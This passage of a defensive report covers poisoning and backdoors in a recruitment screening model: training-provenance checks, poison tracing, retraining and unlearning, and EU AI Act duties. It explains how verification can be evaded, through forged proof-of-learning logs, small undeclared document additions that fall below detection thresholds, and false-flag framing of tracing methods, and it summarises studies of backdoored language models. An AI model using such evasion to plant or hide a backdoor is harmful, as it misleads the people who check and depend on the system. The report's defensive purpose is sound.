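A positive result doesn't show which model came first, because two models that share an ancestor also count as related. It doesn't show that a model is unaltered either, because the models that Paxton-Fear and AISLE modified would probably pass as genuine descendants of the originals. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers counts as independent. However, Draganov and colleagues used such answers to pass a bias from one model to another, even when the models came from different companies.

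### Repeating part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to show that someone carried out the training that produced a model. The method was designed for ownership disputes and outsourced training. During training, the supplier saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, the items in each batch and the hashes of those items. It encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp.

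The verifier starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the training steps up to the next set, and accepts the result if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

W′ denotes the recomputed weights, W denotes the logged weights, and δ allows for the small differences that hardware introduces. If the supplier started from somebody else's model, it also needs a proof for that model.

To save money, the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the screening tool on the 200,000 applications in batches of 100, so one pass through the data takes 2,000 steps. If the contractor saves the weights every 100 steps and the firm repeats only the interval with the largest change, the check takes about 5% of the original computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the 20 saved copies would take up about 320 gigabytes.

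Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) how to forge such a log with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. Their attacks exploit the allowance for noise. They also found that a forger can influence which intervals the verifier repeats. They conclude that a provably secure version will require a better understanding of how deep networks learn. Even without forging the log, a supplier could train on an undeclared document if doing so moved the weights by less than δ.

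### Checking the list of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address the data directly. The supplier gives the verifier its dataset, code, settings and saved weights. Before training, it must also compute a number called a seed from the hashes of all the items:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The supplier uses a hash function to compute a seed from the training items and a random number it chooses. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, so the supplier should not be able to train on one dataset and later present another that fits the saved weights.

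The verifier then checks that the model learned the documents in that order. Language models do unusually well for a while on text they have just trained on, and the researchers measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on document d

Loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a text. M should rise sharply between the last weights saved before the model trained on d and the first saved afterwards. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus the computation needed to repeat any part of the training that looks suspicious. The main experiments used a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

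### Would the checks reveal a few hundred documents?

A supplier could compute the seed from its declared list and then slip extra documents into the batches. The memorisation test cannot find them, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Repeating the training can reveal them if they change the weights enough. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% unrelated text to one of 18 segments of the training run, and repeating that segment gave noticeably different weights.

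Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the extra 5% came to roughly 25 million. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments came to 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of that amount, and an attacker could spread them over the whole run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It can also miss a small direct change to the weights.

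Documents that a supplier declares but secretly omits from training are easier to test for, because the verifier has the text. The researchers could detect the omission of 5% of a segment. But if a supplier left out 250 documents, a 1% sample would include only two or three of them, too few to stand out. And if the supplier claims to have removed 250 poisoned documents but trained on them anyway, those documents are undeclared additions, which the memorisation test cannot detect.

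The method also requires the supplier to show the verifier confidential data, and the verifier needs suitable hardware. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data for that stage doesn't exist when training starts.

Fine-tuning services are easier to check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records evidence for each block of a fine-tuning run. A customer can later have a sample of blocks recomputed inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps the model's weights secret. If a contractor puts 90 doctored applications into 5 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who checks 20 blocks at random has only about a 10% chance of choosing one of the five. If the contractor instead puts one application in each of 90 blocks, the chance of choosing an affected block rises to about 85%, but a single extra application may change the result too little to distinguish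 from hardware noise.

### Evidence from the hardware

A trusted execution environment signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start. The signature can be traced to the processor's manufacturer, so a verifier doesn't have to rely on the supplier's account of what was loaded. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's version covers graphics processors and encrypts the traffic between several of them. As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the lack of such multi-processor support as the main obstacle. However, large training runs use hundreds or thousands of processors, and protecting them all is much harder than protecting one machine.

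A measurement of the software doesn't identify the training data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a design by the company EQTY that also signs any data or code loaded later. If these signatures covered everything the training program read, the firm could compare the signed data with the supplier's declared list and detect even one extra document. This would be a much finer check than repeating part of the training. But someone would also have to read the training program, which could contain poison too, and the supplier would have to use the system from the first step, so nobody can produce this evidence for a model already trained without it.

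Protected environments seem to slow a model only slightly when it is answering prompts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. These figures may not hold for training, in which the processors constantly exchange updates. Older environments protect only a computer's main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes running a full training job inside one as often impractical. It proposes training on ordinary graphics processors and recomputing random parts of their work in the protected area.

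An attacker may also extract secrets from a protected processor by measuring its power use or timing. In 2025 NVIDIA did not claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. This matters if the supplier owns the machines, because the supplier is the party under suspicion. Evidence from machines the supplier rents from an independent cloud company would be more convincing.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

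A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A supplier could apply this to training by publishing a commitment to its dataset, such as a Merkle root, and proving that it ran a known training algorithm on exactly that data. If the proof covered every step, the supplier could not add any undeclared documents, and the firm would not have to trust the hardware.

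*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that a supplier could answer questions about its private data and prove the answers are correct. For example, the firm could ask how many documents mention a particular invented diploma, but it would have to know which diploma to ask about.

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes two systems for proving claims about how a model was trained. Kaizen proves individual training steps and combines the proofs into one short proof. ZKAudit covers both the training and properties of the data.

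Buyers should check exactly what a supplier has proved. The evaluation proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, can show that a model has a stated loss on public text. That loss measures how well the model predicts the text, but doesn't show which other documents the model was trained on.

The main obstacle to proofs of training is the amount of computation they require. Most early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and until very recently researchers considered proofs for training large neural networks impractical. The firm can ask the supplier for a proof, but it shouldn't expect one that covers the whole pre-training of a model with billions of parameters.

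### What the firm can find out about its base model

| Supplier's claim | Who can test it today |
|---|---|
| "We fine-tuned it from this open-weight model" | The firm, by comparing weights, though a shared ancestor would give the same result |
| "We trained it from scratch" | The firm, in part: it can look for open-weight relatives, but not for a parent whose weights are secret |
| "We compressed the original weights and changed nothing else" | The firm, if it has the original weights and the supplier provides the exact build settings |
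| "We trained it mostly on the listed datasets" | A verifier with the supplier's data, code and saved weights, though a forged log might deceive it |
| "We added no other documents, not even 250" | Nobody, unless the supplier recorded every input on protected hardware or can prove every training step |
| "The listed datasets contain no poison" | Nobody |

The firm would probably start by comparing the model's weights with those of other models, because it can do so without asking anyone. If the supplier claims to have trained the model from scratch but the comparison shows that it is closely related to another model, the firm has good reason to distrust the rest of the record.

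The last claim in the table cannot be tested even if the supplier is honest and uses every available method. If the supplier's web crawl picked up 250 poisoned pages, the hardware record and the zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the model was trained on those pages, and the model could still have a backdoor.

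## Tracing and removing poison once it is found

A firm may not learn that its tool is poisoned until recruiters have used it for months. A recruiter might notice that several weak candidates with the same unfamiliar diploma got interviews, or the broker might admit that someone had broken into its database. Provenance records that didn't prevent the attack are still useful at this point, because they show which models the poison could have reached.

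### The response, step by step

1. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the suspicious applications, the tool's decisions, the model files, the training data and the logs to storage that nobody can edit. They do this before anyone corrects a label, because tracing methods need the original model and data.
2. Find every affected model. The firm looks up the suspect source in its manifests, then the dataset versions that contain it, the models trained on those versions, and any compressed copies.
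3. Withdraw or restrict those models. Recruiters can read applications themselves, or the firm can return to an older version that never used the source. It also reviews decisions that the tool has already made.
4. Identify the poisoned items, or the smallest group of records that is sure to contain them all.
5. Repair the model or retrain it.
6. Test the result and put it through the registry's approval procedure as a new version.

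### A tampered batch of 5,000 applications

Suppose the broker reports that someone tampered with a batch of 5,000 applications it had bought from a recruitment agency, but it doesn't know which ones were altered. The batch is the ninth of 12 equal batches in the firm's purchase of 60,000 applications.

By then the firm has trained four models:

- version 1 of the screening tool, on its own 140,000 applications
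- version 2, on those and the broker's first six batches, or 170,000 in all
- version 3, now in use, on all 200,000
- a model that sorts applications by department, on the same 170,000 as version 2

How much work follows depends on what the firm wrote down about each application.

| | Broker and batch | Broker only | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications under suspicion | 5,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
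| Models under suspicion | Version 3 | Versions 2 and 3, and the department model | All four |
| Version to use in the meantime | Version 2 | Version 1 | None |
| Training runs to repeat | One | Two | Two, after a search for the poison |
| Applications in each new run | 195,000 | 140,000 | Depends on the search |

If the firm has recorded only the broker's name, it discards 55,000 applications from the other batches and retrains a department model that was not trained on the bad batch. It could avoid this by asking the broker for a copy of the 5,000 applications in the bad batch and looking for their hashes in its manifest. This works if the firm hashed the applications as they arrived. If it hashed them only after a cleaning script had changed them, the log must also link each cleaned application to its original.

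### From a bad decision to the training data

If nobody warns the firm, it has to start from a suspicious decision. The easiest method is to search the training data for words from the application. If the tool favoured a candidate with an invented diploma, for example, an engineer can search for the diploma's name. This fails when nobody can tell which part of the application caused the decision.

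Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for such cases. It needs the model, all its training data, and the exact input that the model got wrong. It works by clearing innocent data until only the poison is left:

1. For each training item, estimate how the weights in the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that item.
2. Sort the items into two groups with similar effects, using k-means.
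3. Make a copy of the model forget one group, by training it to give every item in that group an equal chance of belonging to each category, while it keeps its answers on the rest.
4. Give the copy the input that went wrong. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the group is innocent.
5. Set the innocent group aside and divide the remaining items again, until no more can be cleared.

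The test in step 4 compares the loss on the wrong answer before and after the model forgets a group of training data. The loss is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. In one experiment with a backdoored image classifier, the original loss was 0.09. Forgetting an unpoisoned group lowered it to 0.02, because poison then made up more of what the model had learned. Forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91.

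Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the items the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned items. A trace took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. The poisoned items it missed seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In an attack with eyeglasses as the trigger, removing the missed photographs lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

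These figures come from image and malware classifiers. In the image backdoor tests, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, a far larger share than 90 doctored applications among 200,000. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that the method works less well when the training data is unbalanced. The firm's data probably is, because employers reject most applicants.

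Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker frames an innocent data provider with an input carefully built to mislead the tracing method. They want a person to confirm the result, and they say that nobody can assign blame without reliable provenance records. A trace might pick out 90 applications, but the firm needs its manifest to know that they came through the agency.

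### Influence estimates

Data attribution asks a more general question, namely how much each training item contributed to a given output. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the item and compare, which would take 200,000 training runs for the firm's data. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model:

influence of z on x = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training item and x is the output under investigation. The gradients g(x) and g(z) describe how the loss on each would respond to a small change in every model weight, and H describes how those responses change as the weights change. A negative result means that counting z more heavily in training would make the output more likely. In a model with a single weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and an H of 4 would give −1.5, so training on z would have made the output more likely.

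For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), such approximations have made it possible to trace the behaviour of large language models to their training data. Older versions did not reliably trace poison even in smaller models. Shan and colleagues got less than 69% precision and recall from influence functions on CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors, while their own method traced the same kind of attack in under two and a half hours.

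In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on three language models closer to the screening tool, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples. Each method ranked the training examples by their influence on a triggered answer. With the older methods, on average fewer than 10 of the top 100 examples were poisoned. The best of these methods was better at finding harmful examples without a trigger, placing 42 to 56 of them in the top 100.

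Nearly all of the top 100 examples ranked by their own method were poisoned. It ignores the weights and compares two things for each example: the model's internal state just before it answers, and how that state would have to change to produce the first word of the answer. Training examples that resemble the bad output in both respects rank highest. The method can then mark the words responsible, which might show the firm that the diploma was the trigger. The developers tested the method themselves, on datasets they built for the purpose and with adapters instead of fully retrained models, so it could perform worse in a real incident.

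In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train the model towards the suspicious output and away from it, then check which training examples the model predicts differently. They report better results than earlier methods, but call finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

Checking an attribution also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to validate its attributions, equivalent to nearly eight months on a single GPU. Different attribution methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. If the firm wants its money back from the broker,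 the two should agree on the methods before either sees a result.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers often save a model's weights several times during training, and returning to one of these checkpoints takes minutes. This removes the poison only if the checkpoint predates the first poisoned example, and training programs normally shuffle the data, which spreads poisoned examples throughout training. If version 3 trained on 100 applications at a time, each step included two or three from the bad batch on average. Even a checkpoint saved a twentieth of the way through would already have learned from more than 200 of them, so the only clean starting point would be the base model.

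Checkpoints are more useful when a firm adds data in stages. If the firm had made version 3 by training version 2 further on the last six batches, it could go back to version 2 and retrain it on the five clean ones.

### Retraining without the source

Retraining from the base model removes the influence of everything the firm leaves out, but it works only if the firm leaves out enough of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated items did not remove the harm, because the model learned it again from the remaining 20%.

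Suppose the bad batch contains 450 doctored applications and the firm traces 360 of them. Deleting only those would leave 90, about as many as the GPT-3.5 experiments suggest an attacker needs. The firm should drop all 5,000 applications in the batch, even though most are probably genuine. With batch-level records, it loses 2.5% of its data instead of the 30% that came from the broker.

Retraining doesn't help if the poison came from the base model. The firm would then need a different base model and would have to repeat every fine-tuning run that started from the old one.

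### Training in separate shards

A developer that expects to delete data can prepare by using SISA training, which *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced. SISA splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, as Deep Partition Aggregation does, but its purpose is to reduce the computation that deletion requires. If a record has to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also trains each model on its shard in slices and saves a copy before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy that predates the record.

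The savings depend on how the firm fills the shards. Suppose it makes 40 shards of 5,000 applications each. If it assigns applications at random, each shard contains about 125 from the bad batch, and the firm has to retrain all 40 models on a total of 195,000 applications, which is no better than retraining one large model. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this among SISA's limitations.

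If each of the broker's batches has its own shard, the firm can switch off one model and let the other 39 vote, without retraining. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes the general strategy of putting data that is likely to be deleted in the same shards. This strategy requires the firm to know the batches before training starts, and it has the same drawbacks as Deep Partition Aggregation. A model trained on one agency's applicants may also judge other people badly. For a tool that takes a few hours to fine-tune, retraining once after an incident is probably better.

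### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model with much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

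None of the methods matched retraining across the attacks. The table gives results for the simplest kind of attack, in which 750 poisoned images out of 50,000 were meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model against a copy of itself | 85.5% |
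| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10.0% |

The last three methods left the classifier worse than the poison had; random guessing among ten categories would score 10%. Further training on clean data worked almost as well as full retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent had some success against those attacks on the image classifier, but much less on GPT-2. A firm would need to know which attack it had suffered to tell which method to choose.

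Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves a model's weights further than the same number of clean items, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. It also moves them at right angles to the direction of clean training, so more clean training does not reverse the shift.

Other studies report better results on small image models. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the weights that matter most to the poisoned items. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a BadNets backdoor when the defender knew of only 10% of the poisoned items. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Yet SSD was one of the eight methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tested.

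*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the difference. Poisoned items that share a pattern, such as a yellow square, tend to depend on a small set of weights, which a method like SSD can weaken. Random wrong labels have no common pattern, and their effects spread across the network, where the same approach fails. REM adds spare neurons to the model, steers the remaining poison into them, and then switches them off. In the paper's comparison, only REM performed well on both kinds of poison, with between 10% and 100% of the poisoned items known. The tests used only two datasets of small images, so they don't overturn the negative result for language models.

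How well a backdoor can be removed from a language model depends heavily on whether the defender knows the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* reports that unlearning with a recovered trigger cut the attack's success rate to about 5% or less in five backdoored models. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor could disable others. They used eight backdoors and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each model for 20 steps to ignore a single trigger.

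In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the model to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training for the same number of steps on clean text had no effect. The researchers suggest that a developer could plant a backdoor on purpose and then remove it, in the hope that this also removes unknown ones planted by an attacker. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds. A backdoor that makes a screening tool always answer "interview" may be more like these than like one that changes the language.

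Unlearning is therefore most attractive to a company that would otherwise have to repeat months of pre-training. The screening firm can retrain its tool from the base model, so it should do that instead.

### Testing the repaired tool

The firm runs the same scans as before the first approval, but it now also has the applications that exposed the attack. If the firm knows the trigger, it can insert the trigger into several hundred clearly unsuitable applications and compare the tool's decisions with and without it. If not, the firm can rerun the suspicious applications through the tool and have recruiters judge them without seeing the tool's answers.

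A test of unlearning has to measure the harm the attack caused. Researchers usually check unlearning by trying to tell from a model's answers whether a given item was in its training data. Most of the methods in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study appeared to have worked by that measure. A more sensitive test, based on random noise the researchers had hidden in the poisoned items, showed that traces remained.

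## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Employers in the EU will eventually have to be able to show the authorities how they protect AI recruitment tools. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for the uses listed in its Annex III. *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary for IT teams, lists recruitment among these uses, along with biometrics, critical infrastructure and access to education.

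The screening firm would be the tool's provider, the role that carries most of the duties. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so the screening firm is a provider even if only its own recruiters use the tool.

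The firm assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the tool before launch. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An authority may therefore not see the records until there is a complaint or an incident.

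### Errors and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" broadly, for work on unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an attacker causes them, and whether the cause lies in the model, its inputs or its training data. The Act separates these problems, covering errors and faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

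Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This paragraph applies if a bug in a cleaning script cuts off long applications before the work history, while paragraph 5 applies if an attacker altered the script to do so. The firm may not know at first which has happened, but a log of the script's version and each application's length before and after cleaning would help in both cases.

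The same paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The screening firm could keep an older version of the tool ready, or have recruiters read applications themselves while the tool is out of service.

Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after launch. Suppose a backdoor sends 40 applicants with the invented diploma to interview. If the firm adds those decisions to next year's training data, it adds 40 new examples that link the diploma to "interview", even if it has deleted the original 90. It is unclear whether retraining once a year counts as continuing to learn, but the firm has reason to check those labels either way.

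Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but this does little against backdoors. Gu and colleagues' backdoored traffic-sign detector was almost as accurate on clean images as the version without a backdoor, so its maker could have declared its accuracy truthfully without revealing the backdoor.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against five kinds of problem:

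- data poisoning
- model poisoning
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The broker's 60,000 applications fall under data poisoning and the downloaded base model under model poisoning, so the firm has to consider both.

### What "where appropriate" leaves open

The law firm Lewis Silkin finds an element of proportionality in paragraph 5, because the measures have to match the risks. But the provider still "shall" take the measures where they are appropriate, so it needs a reason for leaving one out. The provider of a system built entirely from hand-written rules could easily justify leaving out measures against data poisoning, because the system has no training data, but a firm that trains on documents written by strangers, some of them bought from a broker, could hardly argue that poisoning is irrelevant.

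Deciding on individual measures is harder. Looking for near-identical applications takes little time, and the firm would struggle to justify skipping it. A small employer could reasonably decline to train 200 models and combine their outputs by vote. A filter that produces 10,800 false alarms falls between these two cases.

Article 15 sets no thresholds for how many poisoned items a search must find or how many may remain. The firm should therefore record which measures it considered, what it expected each to catch, and why it rejected some of them. It should do this before any incident, because an explanation written afterwards will be less convincing.

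### Suppliers and insiders

The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties". A broker is clearly a third party in the ordinary sense. The Act also uses the term for suppliers in Article 25, on the duties between providers and their suppliers, which refers to "the third party that supplies" a model, tool or component.

A dishonest broker is probably also "unauthorised", though this is less obvious because the firm gave the broker permission to deliver applications. Someone could argue that doctored applications therefore came from an authorised source, but the more sensible reading is that permission covers particular acts, and the firm agreed to receive only genuine applications. Recital 76, in the Act's preamble, supports this reading. A draft standard for Article 15 takes its definition of cybersecurity from that recital, and the definition refers to "malicious third parties". Malice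 depends on intent, so a person who has permission can still be malicious.

Insiders are a more difficult case. An engineer who adds 90 doctored applications to the training data works for the provider and has a valid login, so is neither a third party nor, in the simplest sense, unauthorised. Read narrowly, the first sentence of paragraph 5 would not cover this attack, though it might cover the same act by a labeller who works for an outside contractor.

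Other parts of the Act fill much of this gap. The sentence on data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data set without limiting who the attacker is. Article 10 requires training data to be as free of errors as possible, whoever introduced them. No court has ruled on this, because the requirements do not apply yet.

The firm would gain little by relying on the narrow reading. If nobody can edit both the data and its log, neither an engineer nor an outsider who has stolen an engineer's password can easily hide a change.

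### From "prevent" to "control"

Article 15 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. For the screening firm, these could be:

- Prevent: approve only models from publishers whose identity the firm has checked, and ask the broker for the source of each batch.
- Detect: search the 200,000 applications for poison and scan the finished tool for a backdoor.
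- Respond: when the broker reports a tampered batch, withdraw the tool and go back to a version trained without that batch.
- Resolve: retrain the tool on the remaining data and test it again.
- Control: limit the harm from poison that nobody has found.

"Control for" is the least clear of the five terms. The draft standard defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. The measure can be technical or organisational, and it may run continuously.

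Regular checks on rejected candidates would be one example. If a backdoor sends an applicant to interview, a recruiter will at least meet them, but nobody normally looks again at applicants the tool has wrongly rejected. Suppose poisoned data makes the tool reject 40 good candidates a year. If a recruiter rereads a random 5% of the rejected applications, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40, though the recruiter must still recognise the mistake. If the poisoned data affects only five candidates, the chance falls to 23%.

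Firms may also have to report some cases of poisoning. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. If wrong labels had taught the tool to reject applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the firm would probably have to notify the authorities as well as repair the tool.

Repairing a high-risk system can require the provider to repeat its conformity assessment. This happens when the repair is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. The provider can reduce this risk by describing emergency retraining in the original assessment, including how it would remove a data source and which tests the new version would have to pass.

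### Data origin and technical documentation

Article 10 is the main provision on training data. It requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose. These must cover how the provider collected the data and "the origin of data" (RGPD, *Article 10*, a copy of the amended text). For personal data, the provider must also consider the original purpose of collection. The broker sold applications that people had submitted for particular jobs, and those people may never have expected another company to train a model on their applications. A record of the original employer and vacancy would therefore help with privacy questions as well as poisoning.

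Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible, but Article 10 does not mention poisoning. A job application whose label someone has switched from "reject" to "interview" fails this test. An attack that uses correct labels may pass it, because no single application need contain an error.

It is also uncertain how far Article 10 applies to the data used to train the base model. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which clearly includes the firm's 200,000 applications. The text that another company used to train the base model also helped to fit those parameters, but the firm depends on the supplier for information about that text.

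Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include a description of how the provider developed the system. This must cover any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and explain how the provider "used, integrated or modified" them, according to the copy of the annex published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. For the screening tool, the provider must name the base model and describe the fine-tuning and any later compression.

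Annex IV also requires information on the provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. Together with Article 10, this makes data origin an explicit part of the provider's records. The annex covers cybersecurity measures and test results too.

Small companies can use a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The Commission must create the form, and assessment bodies must accept it.

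### Logs and quality management

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, to make risky situations traceable and help the provider monitor the system after launch. These logs cover the system's use, so they do not show where its training data came from.

The logs could still save the firm a great deal of work after an attack. If each entry contains the tool's version and the hash of its model files, the firm can list every applicant whom the poisoned version assessed. Without the version, it might have to review every decision since launch. Article 12 does not mention model hashes, so the firm has to decide to include them.

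Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for meeting the Act's requirements. The system must cover data management from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention, as well as testing, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping. Article 17 mentions collecting and acquiring data but, unlike Article 10 and Annex IV, does not specifically mention where the data came from. The Omnibus requires these procedures to be proportionate to the provider's size, though even a small provider must keep the rigour needed for compliance.

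None of these provisions requires a model registry or digital signatures on models or datasets. Annex IV requires the responsible people to sign test reports, but their signatures do not protect a model file from later changes. High-risk systems also have to be in an EU database, which describes them to authorities and the public but does not control which version of a model a company runs.

A firm could therefore meet the wording on data origin by writing that it bought 60,000 applications from a named broker on a certain date. But an authority could not use that statement to check later whether the dataset in storage was the one the broker had delivered. It could check this with a signed manifest, and could use a registry to check whether the model version in use is the one the firm tested.

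### The draft cybersecurity standard

A forthcoming standard, prEN 18282, will give more detailed instructions. Its stated purpose is to help providers meet Article 15(5). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their national members for comment in May 2026.

The draft sets a fixed order of steps. The provider determines the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies the vulnerabilities, threats and resulting risks, then chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. For the screening firm, one vulnerability is that its tool learns from text written by outsiders, and the corresponding threat is that someone plants doctored applications.

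The draft has separate clauses for data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided according to the five verbs of Article 15: prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for. A provider following it would have to consider, for example, how to detect a poisoned base model and how to limit the damage if detection fails. Separate clauses suit the screening firm, which can search its own applications but not the base model's training data.

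Another clause covers tests of resistance to poisoning. The chapter on testing also covers acceptance criteria and when a system should be tested again. The firm could run such a resistance test by adding 90 harmless marked applications to a copy of its data and counting how many its searches flag. If they flag 80, the recall is 89% for that kind of poison. The result would not apply if an attacker wrote a different kind of application.

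The documentation chapter has separate parts for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. Most of the firm's manifests, search results and approval decisions would fit under one of these.

The draft also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Providers would benefit from these, since Article 15 contains none. But a fixed recall figure would be hard to justify, because recall depends heavily on the kind of poison.

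CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that risks specific to AI "cannot be fully eliminated" and offer no guarantee against every attack. They also accept that some techniques are not yet available for every type of system. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative but must justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, the firm cannot inspect its base model's training data, but it could instead verify the publisher's signature, scan the model on arrival and scan the tool again after fine-tuning. A vague claim that the better technique was too expensive would be a poor justification.

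Article 15 refers to the training data set when it describes data poisoning, but the draft's definition also covers data that a system uses when it produces answers (inference) or looks up information for them (retrieval). Suppose the screening tool checks diplomas against a database of recognised qualifications. An attacker who adds the invented diploma to that database can change the tool's decisions without touching its training data or weights. A manifest of the 200,000 training applications would not reveal this, so the firm should also log changes to the database and restrict who can edit it.

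The draft leaves ordinary IT security to other standards, so a provider also needs those standards to deal with something like the malicious torchtriton package. It does not replace the data governance requirements either, so following it would not be enough to comply with Article 10.

### Where the standards stand

The draft, prEN 18282, carries a warning that it should not yet be referred to as a European Standard. In Germany, the enquiry closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *Artificial intelligence*, a page from StandICT.eu, a European project that follows standards work, also lists prEN 18282 as a draft, but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence of the standard's current status.

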